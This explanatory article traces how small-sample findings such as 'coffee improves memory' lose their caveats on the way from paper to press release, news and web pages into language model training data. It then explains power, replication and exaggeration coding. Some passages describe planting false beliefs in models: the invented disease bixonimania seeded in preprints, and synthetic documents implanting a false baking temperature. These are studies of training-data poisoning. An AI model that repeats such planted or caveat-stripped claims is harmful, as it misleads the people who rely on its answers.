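# How small-sample science factoids spread through social media and into language model beliefs

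## The path from a study to a model's answer

A science factoid is a short, confident statement of a scientific finding, such as "coffee improves memory", that circulates without its sample size, conditions or uncertainty. It can begin in a study of a few dozen people. Journalists and social media users repeat it, and website owners copy it. Companies then collect text from those websites to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone who later asks a chatbot about coffee and memory may get the same statement, with no mention of how few people were studied.

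Merriam-Webster defines *factoid* as either "an invented fact believed to be true because it appears in print" or a brief, usually trivial fact. Norman Mailer coined the word in his 1973 book about Marilyn Monroe, with invented facts in mind. Neither sense quite fits a claim about coffee, because the first presumes the claim is false and the second presumes it is true. A science factoid may be true, false or unsettled, and its distinguishing feature is that its caveats are missing. A caveat is any detail that limits a finding, such as the number of participants, who they were, the effect size (how large the difference was), the study's design, a hedge like "may", or a later failure to replicate, when researchers repeat a study and do not get the same result.

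### False, overstated, unsettled

People who call a factoid "wrong" can mean very different things. Sometimes they mean that the finding is false. A clear example is bixonimania, an eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented to see whether chatbots would pick it up. She recounts the experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Because she made the condition up, any answer that treats it as real is false.

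A true finding can also be overstated. Coffee may have helped one group of students remember one word list, but "coffee improves memory" claims far more. Overstatement can itself cause harm. *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles shared* (Haber, Smith and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that 200,000 patients in Britain temporarily stopped taking statins after the press covered two studies linking the drugs to high rates of side effects. Both research teams later withdrew their conclusions and conceded that they had overstated the case for cause and effect.

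The remaining fault is presenting an unsettled claim as settled. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, argues that this is the usual problem with everyday health questions, such as whether magnesium helps with sleep, because most of them lack the decades of research behind vaccines. McNeil founded Metafact, a service built around such questions, and is not a neutral party, but the distinction is sound. It also applies to retractions, because a retraction removes a paper's support for a claim and reopens the question without proving the opposite. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It named one paper as the most directly relevant but did not mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017.

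The difference matters when testing a model. A true-or-false quiz will catch a belief in bixonimania, but it may well accept "coffee improves memory" because some study did find that. The claims about magnesium can't sensibly be marked true or false.

### From the paper to the web page

The full path runs from paper to press release, news story, social media posts and web pages, and then into a training corpus (the text from which a model first learns). From there, the finding reaches an answer through the model's stored knowledge or through documents the model looks up. As an invented example of what can be lost along the way, suppose a psychologist randomly assigns 40 students to drink regular or decaffeinated coffee, and those who drink regular coffee later recall slightly more words from a list.

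The psychologist's paper should contain nearly everything a reader needs to judge the result. But information can be lost even there, because the abstract omits most of the method and the authors decide how strongly to word their claims. A study this small also has low statistical power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a modest effect, so the effects that get published tend to look larger than they are. Haber and colleagues reviewed 50 of the health studies shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015, along with 64 news articles about them. Their reviewers judged the causal language too strong for the evidence in 34% of the studies and 48% of the news articles, so a good deal of the overstatement was present before journalists covered the research. They also found that 58% of the news articles misreported the question, the results, the intervention or the population. These figures describe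 the most shared studies and articles, not health research or health journalism as a whole.

Universities and journals usually present a paper to journalists in a press release, a few hundred words meant to make the work sound worth covering. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* summarises earlier observational research, which found that news content follows press releases closely and that many exaggerations in the news are already in the release. *Claims of causality in health news* reports a randomised trial in which some press releases received suggested sentences about what the study could show about cause and effect. Such a sentence appeared in 20% of news stories when the release contained one, and in almost none when it did not. The difference was smaller when releases were compared by randomly assigned group, 15% against 10%, and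 the margin of error included no effect. The safer reading is that journalists rarely add a caveat that the press office left out, and usually drop the ones it included.

The headline turns a finding about 40 students into a claim about coffee drinkers in general. Linguists call an unquantified statement about a whole category a generic, and this form leaves out the sample size. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) sorts changes in retelling into causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism, using 800 pairs that match a finding in a paper with its version in a news story or tweet. In the coffee example, certainty and generality both change, but the causal wording may be fair because the psychologist ran an experiment.

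Retelling can understate a finding as well as exaggerate it. In an analysis of 1.1 million paired findings, *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) found that journalists tend to downplay the certainty of findings from abstracts and to overstate findings from limitations sections. Someone who compares a news story only with the abstract could miss the overstatement.

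A post may keep the headline and a link. Once a user retypes the claim as a caption or a list item, the link is lost, and readers can no longer follow it back to the study of 40 students. Web pages then copy the claim from posts and from one another. By the end of this retelling chain, twenty pages that all derive from one news story look like twenty independent sources.

### From the web page to the answer

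*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a language model's basic task as estimating a probable next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. In training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a passage. The training program compares these with the token that actually came next and slightly adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make that token more probable. If "memory" follows "coffee improves" on thousands of pages, that continuation becomes more probable, and the procedure does not check the claim against a study.

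A training corpus typically contains between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages, from which developers filter out duplicates and unwanted material. Common Crawl excludes pages that require a login, which includes a lot of social media. A viral post may therefore enter a corpus mainly through the open pages that quote it.

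*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists errors in the training corpus among the reasons that newly trained models produce falsehoods. Another source of error, which the paper analyzes mathematically, is arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The result also bears on caveats, although they did not test this. A sample size is as arbitrary as a birthday, since nothing about coffee implies 40 students rather than 60. If thousands of pages repeat the claim but only one gives the sample size, a model could be expected to repeat the claim fluently and either guess the number or leave it out.

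After this first stage, called pretraining, developers train the model further to behave like an assistant. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good responses. In preference tuning, people pick the better of two responses, and the model learns to produce more responses like the ones they picked. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such later training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A famous myth may therefore disappear from a model's answers even though it appears often in the pretraining corpus. An obscure factoid about coffee is presumably less likely to be corrected this way.

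The same stage can discourage hedging. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and preference tuning passes that preference on to the model. The tests that developers compete on also reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold and subtract points for wrong answers, so that a model below the threshold scores better by abstaining. All of this concerns confidence in general. Whether it also makes a model drop the words "in a study of 40 students" needs a separate test.

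Everything so far concerns stored knowledge, meaning what a model can answer from its weights alone. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. The model then answers from both those passages and its weights. Stoltz and colleagues give the example of a question about the age of an actor who has just died, where the weights hold an old version of the actor's Wikipedia page and a search finds the new one. For a model to give a factoid's caveat from stored knowledge, it must have learned the caveat in pretraining and retained it through every later stage. With retrieval, the caveat only has to be on the page that the search returns and then make it into the answer. The 40 students may reappear after years of being left out if that page is the original paper, but not if it is a list of coffee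 facts. It is seldom possible to tell from an answer alone whether it came from stored knowledge or retrieval, and the remedies differ, so a tester has to run the same question with search switched off.

### What it means for a model to believe a claim

In operational terms, a model believes a claim if it affirms the claim across different wordings and relies on it when answering related questions. Repeating the claim once is weak evidence of belief, because the model may have echoed the wording of the question or produced one of several answers that it would give on different tries.

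Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *Believe It or Not* why the second half of that definition is needed. They trained a model on artificial documents in which cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then asked it about cakes, and also had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also argued with the model, and compared its internal activity on the planted claim with its activity on true statements. Models that were only given the false fact as an instruction also used it in such tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on the documents mostly kept it, unless the claim flatly contradicted basic knowledge.

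*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives a broader reason to use the word "belief". Smolin and Wilder asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about the same case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease and whether to order a test. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions shifted when the same choice was presented as a bet instead of a probability threshold. The questions were about particular patients, games and experiments, not general claims about coffee, so the study supports using the word more than it supports any conclusion about factoids.

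Philosophers disagree about whether any of this is belief in the full sense. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest form of attributing mental states to models, in which those states need not be equivalent to human ones. Others remain deeply sceptical, and Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still decline to call this belief.

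### Two questions, and evidence in separate links

Someone tracing the coffee claim into a model needs to find out whether the model kept the sample size and other caveats or only the headline. They also need to find out whether the model holds the claim because of how often the corpus repeated it or because of how reliable its sources were, meaning how often they are right. Frequency and reliability can conflict. For example, a thousand web pages may repeat the result from 40 students while one large, careful trial finds nothing. Slocum and colleagues cite some earlier studies in which the more frequent claim prevailed and others in which models favored sources that looked trustworthy.

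No known study follows one real factoid along the whole path, so connecting the separate links that researchers have measured requires an inference, even if a reasonable one. The studies used different claims, years and models, so their numbers cannot be multiplied together. For example, Haber and colleagues' review found overstated language in 48% of news articles, but those articles were the most-shared health stories of 2015, and nobody has shown what share of any training corpus resembles them.

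Bixonimania comes closest to a complete trace. Osmanovic Thunström planted the name in blogs and in preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Chatbots began to suggest the condition to users who described sore eyelids and long hours at a screen, usually after going through more likely causes. A peer-reviewed article then cited it as an emerging condition, which she thinks made the models more likely to treat it as real. Chatbots offered the diagnosis even though she had stated in the preprints' methods that the whole paper was made up and its 50 participants did not exist. The trace is still incomplete because it did not start with a genuine finding, and her account in Scientific American does not separate what the models had learned in training from what they found by searching the web.

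## Finding the original study and judging what it can support

A reader can't tell what a factoid has lost in retelling without finding the study it came from. For the coffee claim, that means tracing it from a list of coffee facts back to the psychologist's paper, then judging how much a result from 40 students can support.

### Getting to the primary paper

The primary paper is the one whose authors collected the data, and its methods section describes how they did it. The most detailed version of the claim is the best starting point, because a number, a university or a researcher's name is much easier to search for than "coffee improves memory". News stories usually name the journal or the university, and the university's press release normally identifies the paper. Archived copies of a web page sometimes contain a link that an editor later removed.

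A citation often leads only to a review article, a textbook or another news story. The next step is to follow the reference attached to the sentence that makes the claim, sometimes through several documents. A review may be no stronger evidence than a single study, even though it looks stronger. *Psychology, replication & beyond* quotes the psychologist Giner-Sorolla's observation that textbooks, press reports and narrative reviews often rest their conclusions on one influential article.

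Sometimes the paper exists but measures something else. It may report reaction times, or the effects of caffeine on mice, and mention human memory only in the introduction. A paper can support the factoid only if its results section reports the outcome that the factoid describes. Sometimes there is no study at all, as with bixonimania. A failed search can't prove that no study exists, so it helps to record which databases and search terms turned up nothing.

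### What to write down

The basic facts about a study are how many people the researchers analyzed in each group (which may be fewer than they recruited), who those people were, what they measured and when, and how they designed the study. The design matters most for causal claims. An experiment that randomly assigns people to drink coffee or not can support "coffee improves memory", while a survey of coffee drinkers can only show that coffee drinking and better memory are correlated.

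Readers can easily miss the size of an effect because many papers emphasize the p-value instead. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when it is below 0.05. Readers can better judge whether the difference is large enough to matter from Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If students' scores on the word list have a standard deviation of 4 words, *d* = 0.3 means a difference of 1.2 words. The 95% confidence interval around the estimate gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

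The remaining entries come from later work. Google Scholar's list of papers that cite the study may include a replication or a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, and the journal's own page should show any retraction. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes replication, which requires new data, from reproducibility, which means recovering the reported result from the original data. A reproducible result can still be a fluke, because reanalyzing data from 40 students does not make the sample larger.

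A lack of published replications is weak evidence for or against a study's claim, because replications are rare. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found an eligible replication for only 24 of 89 highly cited studies. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a review of 100 high-impact journals in which replications made up 1% of published studies.

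### Why small samples mislead

Suppose that coffee really does improve recall, by *d* = 0.3, and that the psychologist divides the 40 students into two groups of 20. The study's power, here its chance of producing a significant result, is approximately:

power ≈ Φ(*d* × √(*n*/2) − 1.96)

Here *n* is the number of people per group, Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and 1.96 is the cutoff for significance at the 0.05 level. The value in brackets comes to −1.01, which gives a power of about 16%. An exact calculation for a sample this small gives about 15%, so about 85 of every 100 such studies would miss a real effect.

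The other 15 would find it but greatly overestimate it. The smallest effect that can reach significance is:

smallest significant *d* ≈ 2.02 × √(2/*n*)

The cutoff is slightly higher here, at 2.02, because the sample is small. With 20 people per group, the smallest significant *d* is about 0.64, more than twice the true effect. The coffee drinkers would have to recall about 2.6 more words than the other group, when the real benefit is 1.2. The average significant estimate would be around *d* = 0.8. *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* likewise explains that a small study can detect a true effect only when chance makes it look much larger. This can happen without any dishonesty. If journals then favor significant results, readers see the overestimates.

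The confidence interval gives some warning of how imprecise the estimate is, though the headline would leave it out. If the psychologist reported *d* = 0.7, the interval would run from about 0.06 to 1.34, or from almost no benefit to a very large one.

Low power also makes it more likely that a significant result is simply false. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* gives the formula for the positive predictive value, or PPV, which is the probability that a significant result reflects a real effect:

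PPV = (power × *R*) / (power × *R* + α)

The term α is the false positive rate, usually 0.05, and *R* is the number of true ideas for every false one among those that researchers test. If one idea in ten is true, *R* is 1/9, and 100 of every 1,000 studies test a true idea. With 15% power, 15 of those 100 studies give a significant result. Of the 900 that test a false idea, 45 give one by chance. Only 15 of the 60 significant results, or one in four, are real. With 80% power, 80 of the 125 significant results, or 64%, would be real.

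Nobody knows *R*. If half of all tested ideas were true, the same 40-person study would have a PPV of 75%. Caffeine is a known stimulant, so a modest effect on memory is more likely than, say, an effect of mug color. The formula also assumes that the psychologist ran one planned test. Trying several word lists and reporting only the best one would raise the false positive rate above 5% and lower the PPV. The one-in-four figure therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate the PPV for psychology as a whole.

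To have 80% power, the conventional target, the psychologist would need:

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

For *d* = 0.3, the formula gives roughly 175 people per group, or 350 in all. Because the formula squares *d*, an effect half as large requires four times as many people. The value of *d* should come from larger studies or be the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Using the small study's own estimate is circular, and if that estimate is inflated, the study will look better powered than it was.

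Real studies are often this weak. In 2013 Button and colleagues estimated that the median power of 730 neuroscience studies was 21%, using the pooled result of each meta-analysis as an estimate of the true effect. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* compares their work with a survey of 70 studies that the statistician Jacob Cohen carried out half a century earlier. Cohen found average power of 18% for small effects, 48% for medium effects and 83% for large ones.

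However, the 21% figure should not be applied to every neuroscience paper. Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalyzed the same 730 studies and found several distinct groups. Power was extremely low in meta-analyses that had found no effect, and particularly low in studies linking a trait to a gene chosen in advance. This is partly arithmetic, because when the true effect is zero, the calculated power is just the 5% false positive rate.

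### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

These calculations predict that many published effects should shrink or disappear when someone repeats the study with more people. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, which reported repeats of 100 studies from three psychology journals. The studies had been published in 2008, and the repeats used the original materials where possible. Of the 97 studies with positive results originally, 35 (36%) gave a significant result in the same direction when repeated. About 89 should have done so if the original effects had all been real and accurately estimated. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

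The newest large project is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Team members reran some experiments with new volunteers and found fresh data for studies that had used government statistics (The New York Times, 2026). In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues report replication results for 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. In a 2025 project on exercise research, *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research*, 28% of studies replicated.

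The other half of social science isn't necessarily false. Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen ways of deciding whether a study had replicated, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) tested such methods on simulated data resembling SCORE's and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a reliable verdict. When they combined each pair using a method that accounts for originals being selected because they were significant, they found evidence of some effect in 73% of 225 pairs.

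The shrinkage is harder to dispute, because the average correlation was smaller in the replications than in the original studies in all six fields that van Aert and colleagues compared, from economics to sociology. A factoid's number is probably too large if it comes from a single statistically significant study, even when the direction of the effect is right.

### When a small sample is enough

A sample of a few dozen people can be adequate when the effect is large. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* reports simulations in which the true difference is one standard deviation (*d* = 1). Power is 78% with 16 people per group, 46% with eight, and 22% with four. Testing each student both with and without coffee can also help, because it removes much of the variation between individuals.

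The Open Science Collaboration's results show that sample size alone can be a misleading guide to whether a finding will replicate. Half of the cognitive psychology findings replicated (21 of 42), but only a quarter of the social psychology findings did (14 of 55). Yet the cognitive studies were smaller, with median sample sizes of roughly 37 and 23 in the two journals that published them, compared with 73 and 76 for the social studies. The cognitive effects were larger on average, and cognitive psychologists more often test the same people under every condition. Across the whole project, findings with larger original effects and lower original p-values were more likely to replicate, but findings with larger original samples were not.

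This doesn't mean that small samples are better. Researchers who study large effects need fewer participants, so the smaller studies in these data tended to examine larger effects. But rejecting every study with fewer than 100 people would have excluded many of the findings that held up.

Some findings from modest samples have held up in very large replications, so dismissing a study only because its sample is small can be a mistake. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which 181 participants were more willing to travel 20 minutes for a $20 discount when the item was cheap than when it was expensive. A replication with 7,228 participants found the same pattern.

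### Citations and journal prestige are poor shortcuts

A paper can be cited hundreds of times and still fail to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared 80 papers from three replication projects, one in psychology, one in economics, and one covering social science papers in *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, a gap of about 16 a year. The gap persisted after the failures became public, and only 12% of the later citations examined acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, but note that their data cannot establish the cause.

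Their result soon became a distorted factoid itself, and only someone who opened the paper could tell. In the paper, replicable papers "are cited 153 times less", meaning they receive 153 fewer citations. UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, repeated "153 times less" without making that clear. Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* turned it into a claim that researchers cited the failed papers over 150 times more often. Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate 'get more citations'* gave the annual gap for *Nature* and *Science* as 38 to 44 citations. In the paper, those numbers are the journals' impact factors, or how often other researchers cite their typical recent paper in a year.

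In the blog post *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), which takes its title from the paper, Carol Ting and the statistician Andrew Gelman question the finding itself. They object to labeling a study "nonreplicable" when one replication misses a p-value threshold. One reader adds that strange results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more attention, which would explain the pattern without lenient reviewers.

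Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, challenges Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's statistics. They used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the citation counts equals their mean, but in their data the mean was 438 and the variance was 504,639. Raff used a model that allowed for the extra variation and for differences between fields, and found no relationship between replication and citations in the three original fields. In medicine, papers that replicated had more citations.

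The Poisson objection is weaker than those numbers suggest, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, which are designed for cases where the model's variance assumption is wrong. The choice of papers may matter more. Raff analyzed 139 papers after failing to work out how they had arrived at 80. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's figure captions probably explain the number, because they indicate that the only psychology papers included were those where experts had bet on the replication in advance. That would leave 41 of the 100 psychology papers, plus 18 from economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*, for a total of 80. The citation gap may therefore be specific to that subset.

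So it is unclear whether papers that fail to replicate attract more citations. Even so, a high citation count is weak evidence that a finding will replicate, at least in psychology, where *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also reports that citations do not predict replicability. The finding that few later papers mention a failed replication does not depend on the disputed model.

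Failed replications do seem to reduce citations somewhat, at least in psychology. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 papers and estimated an average decline of 14% after a failed replication. In economics, *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters and Fiala) found that critical comments published in the *American Economic Review* had no effect on the original paper's citations, even when they identified substantive problems. Researchers in both fields go on citing the original, so papers that mention the finding without the failed replication or critical comment keep appearing online.

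Journal prestige is no better a guide. *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* reports no association between journal impact factor and statistical power across 650 neuroscience studies. It also cites evidence that higher-ranked journals in cognitive neuroscience and psychology publish studies with lower power.

### Grading the study

The checks below help readers decide how firmly to state the finding. They should not be added up into a score, because one fatal problem, such as a retraction, can outweigh good results on all the other checks.

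| Check | Supports a firmer claim | Calls for a weaker claim |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The methods section describes how the authors collected the data | The trail ends at a review, a news story or nothing |
| Outcome | The researchers measured what the factoid describes | They measured something related, such as alertness instead of memory |
| Population | Participants resemble the people the factoid covers | Participants come from one narrow group, or are animals |
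| Design | Random assignment, if the claim is about cause and effect | A correlation presented as cause and effect |
| Power | Enough people to detect a realistic effect | Enough people to detect only a very large effect |
| Effect size | Even the low end of the interval would matter in practice | The interval includes effects close to zero |
| Plausibility | The result fits well-tested earlier findings | The result is surprising and stands alone |
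| Later evidence | Independent replications, or a meta-analysis that allows for selective publication | A large, careful replication that found little, or a retraction |

The invented coffee study is strong on source, outcome and design but weak on population, power and effect size, and nobody has replicated it. That makes "coffee improves memory" unsettled rather than false. A fair summary would be that in one experiment with 40 students, those who drank regular coffee recalled slightly more words than those who drank decaf. If a trial with 350 people then found a difference close to zero, a fair summary would have to begin with that trial. If several large trials found a benefit of about one word, "coffee slightly improves recall of word lists" would be reasonable, though still far from the original headline.

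## Checking what the paper, press release and news story each claimed

After deciding what the coffee study can support, a reader can check whether the psychologist, a university press officer or a journalist was the first to claim more than that. This involves coding the paper, the press release and the news story for the same details and comparing them.

### Coding each version

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, used a coding scheme that works for one claim as well as for hundreds. Its scale for causal wording has seven levels. The bottom two are for texts that make no statement about a relationship, or that deny there is one. For coffee and memory, the other five would look like this, from weakest to strongest:

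- "coffee drinking is associated with better memory"
- "coffee drinking is linked to better memory"
- "coffee might improve memory"
- "coffee can improve memory"
- "coffee improves memory"

Coders rate the title and first two sentences of a press release or news story, because writers usually put the main claim there. In a paper, they look at the abstract and discussion. They count a release or story as exaggerated if its main statement is stronger than any in the paper. They also sort advice into four levels: none, implicit advice, explicit advice to someone other than the public (such as doctors), and explicit advice to the public.

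This method measures how far a claim departs from the paper, which may itself be wrong. If the psychologist overclaims in the abstract, a journalist who repeats the overclaim is counted as accurate. Some steps on the scale also matter less to readers than others. *Claims of causality in health news* groups "may" and "might" with "associated" and "linked" as cautious wording, and "can" with the plain causal verb as strong wording, based on earlier research into which phrases readers tell apart. So the most important step to look for is from "might improve" to "can improve".

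Sumner and colleagues applied the causal scale only to correlational studies. It would not show that the coffee claim lost its sample size and population, so each needs its own row. Winters, Larsson and colleagues (2019) scored press releases and news stories on a longer, twelve-item checklist that included sample size, study design, numerical results, the most important limitations and funding.

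A second person should code at least some of the texts, because the coding takes more judgment than it appears to. Coders agreed 91% of the time in Sumner and colleagues' study and 85% of the time in Winters and colleagues' study, where agreement was only moderate after accounting for chance.

The table below applies the method to a James Cook University press release about compression stockings for soccer players. Mary Chris Jaklevic, a reporter for HealthNewsReview.org, which reviewed health news and press releases, criticized the release in *How mundane health findings can be prettied up with PR magic* (2019).

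| Detail | The study | The release's title and its quotation from a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 20 players, ten of them in compression stockings | Not given |
| Population | Players in a single match | "soccer matches" in general |
| Outcome | Agility, heel-rise and endurance tests after the match | "performance in soccer matches" |
| Causal wording | A comparison of players with and without stockings | "a winning advantage"; "confirmed that there is a protective effect" |
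| Hedges | Needed, with so few players | "may be crucial", which hedges the effect's importance but not its existence |
| Advice | Too little evidence to support any | Implicit, since the title calls the stockings a "performance enhancer" |

With ten players per group, a difference has to reach about *d* = 0.94 to be statistically significant, so any significant benefit was probably an overestimate. Readers of the release could not have judged that because, according to Jaklevic, it contained no data on the benefit. The word "confirmed" came from a quoted researcher, so the press office was not solely responsible. Someone tracing the claim further would add a column for each news story and one for the paper's abstract, in case the researchers also used "confirmed" there.

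### What researchers claim in their own papers

Researchers often widen a claim before any press officer sees it. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, reviewed all 533 prospective studies that the *Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ* published between January 2022 and May 2023. In 52.5% of the papers, the researchers drew at least one conclusion that was not limited to the national population they had studied. One team wrote that a vaccine "is safe, well-tolerated, and highly effective" in children aged 2–71 months, without mentioning where the children lived.

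Peters and colleagues found no association between the breadth of a paper's conclusions and either its sample size or the number of countries it covered. This makes the broad conclusions more worrying than if they had come mainly from large, international studies. Researchers acknowledged limits on generalizing in 335 of the papers, but generalized anyway in 175 of those.

The 52.5% figure counts every paper with at least one generalized claim, even one hedged with "may", and the reviewers looked only at nationality. Many treatments probably do work similarly in different countries, but some don't. Peters and colleagues cite evidence that clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, is less effective in Pacific Islanders. Only 29 of the 285 papers with generalized claims gave any reason to expect results to carry over from one country to another. The studies were also fairly large, with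 median samples of several hundred people or more in every journal, so they are weak evidence of how researchers write up a study of 40 people.

House style seems to explain much of the difference. About 77% of *Lancet* papers stated a result as a generic, compared with 12% of *JAMA* papers. *JAMA* tells its authors to avoid overgeneralization, while the *Lancet* asks its authors for a "general interpretation" of their results, and Peters and colleagues suspect that these instructions play a part. Psychologists may use generics even more. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) reports that an earlier study by DeJesus and colleagues found generics in the title, highlights or abstract of almost 90% of psychology papers.

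The abstract is the most important part of a paper to check because press officers and journalists are most likely to read it. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* examined "spin", which means emphasizing a treatment's benefits beyond what the trial showed, and concluded that spin in press releases and news was probably related to spin in the abstract. Only four of the study's 41 news stories contained spin that was absent from the abstract.

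### What press officers and journalists add and leave out

Press releases often omit the sample size. *Press Releases by Academic Medical Centers* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2009) analyzed 200 releases that 20 American medical centers issued in 2005. Of the 95 about primary research on people, 22 (23%) omitted the number of participants and 32 (34%) did not quantify the main result. Eight releases described studies with fewer than 30 participants, where a warning about sample size matters most, but only one included such a warning. Eight releases are too few for a reliable percentage.

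One of the releases, titled "Lung-sparing treatment for cancer proving effective," called the treatment safe and effective for some patients with early lung cancer. The study had 70 patients and no comparison group, and the release included no caution about either. Researchers share some of the blame with press officers. All 20 centers asked investigators to approve releases, and Woloshin and colleagues judged that investigators' quotes overstated the findings in 26% of the releases that included them.

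*To Report or Repeat*, in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, argues that press releases exist to attract reporters' interest, and that the study wrongly implied that press offices, rather than journalists, are responsible for poor reporting. Woloshin and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined any news coverage, so they could not show what journalists did with the releases.

In a 2014 study, Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration.

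| Exaggeration beyond the paper | Share of releases | Share of news stories when the release had it | Share of news stories when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlational studies | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Claims about people from studies of animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

For causal claims, the odds of exaggeration in the news were 20 times as high when the press release was exaggerated as when it was not. The odds ratio was 6.5 for advice and 56 for claims about people. Odds are the ratio of exaggerated stories to unexaggerated ones, so an odds ratio of 20 does not mean that exaggeration was 20 times as common. For causal claims, it was four and a half times as common, at 81% of stories when the release was exaggerated and 18% when it was not.

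These figures are correlations. Some papers may be easy to exaggerate, so a press officer and a journalist could make the same mistake independently. But journalists are known to copy from releases, and the same pattern appeared in a second set of releases and stories. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covered 534 releases from journals such as *Nature* and the *Lancet*. Exaggeration was less common in these releases, at 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 80% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 26% when the release did not.

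Journalists sometimes add a sample size that the press release left out. Winters and colleagues studied 170 releases from medical universities in five countries, along with 496 news stories about the same research. The sample size appeared in 64% of the releases and 62% of the stories. Stories included it 75% of the time when the release did and 35% of the time when it did not, so some journalists dropped the number and others looked it up. They were much less likely to look up a missing figure for the finding. When a release did not quantify the finding, only 6% of stories did, compared with 82% when the release had. The gap was smaller for limitations, which appeared in 11% of stories when the release omitted them and 48% when it included them.

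If a news story about the coffee claim leaves out the sample size, that is weak evidence that the press release left it out too. A missing effect size is stronger evidence that the release never gave one.

### The most shared studies of 2015

Most news stories reach few people, and a factoid is more likely to come from one that spreads, so Haber and colleagues started from social media. They searched NewsWhip, a database that counts how often people share links, for 2015 news about health research. They then worked down the list from the most shared article, alternating between Twitter and Facebook, until they had 50 papers that each tested whether an exposure was related to a health outcome in people. They went through 231 articles, and 64 qualified as reports on those papers.

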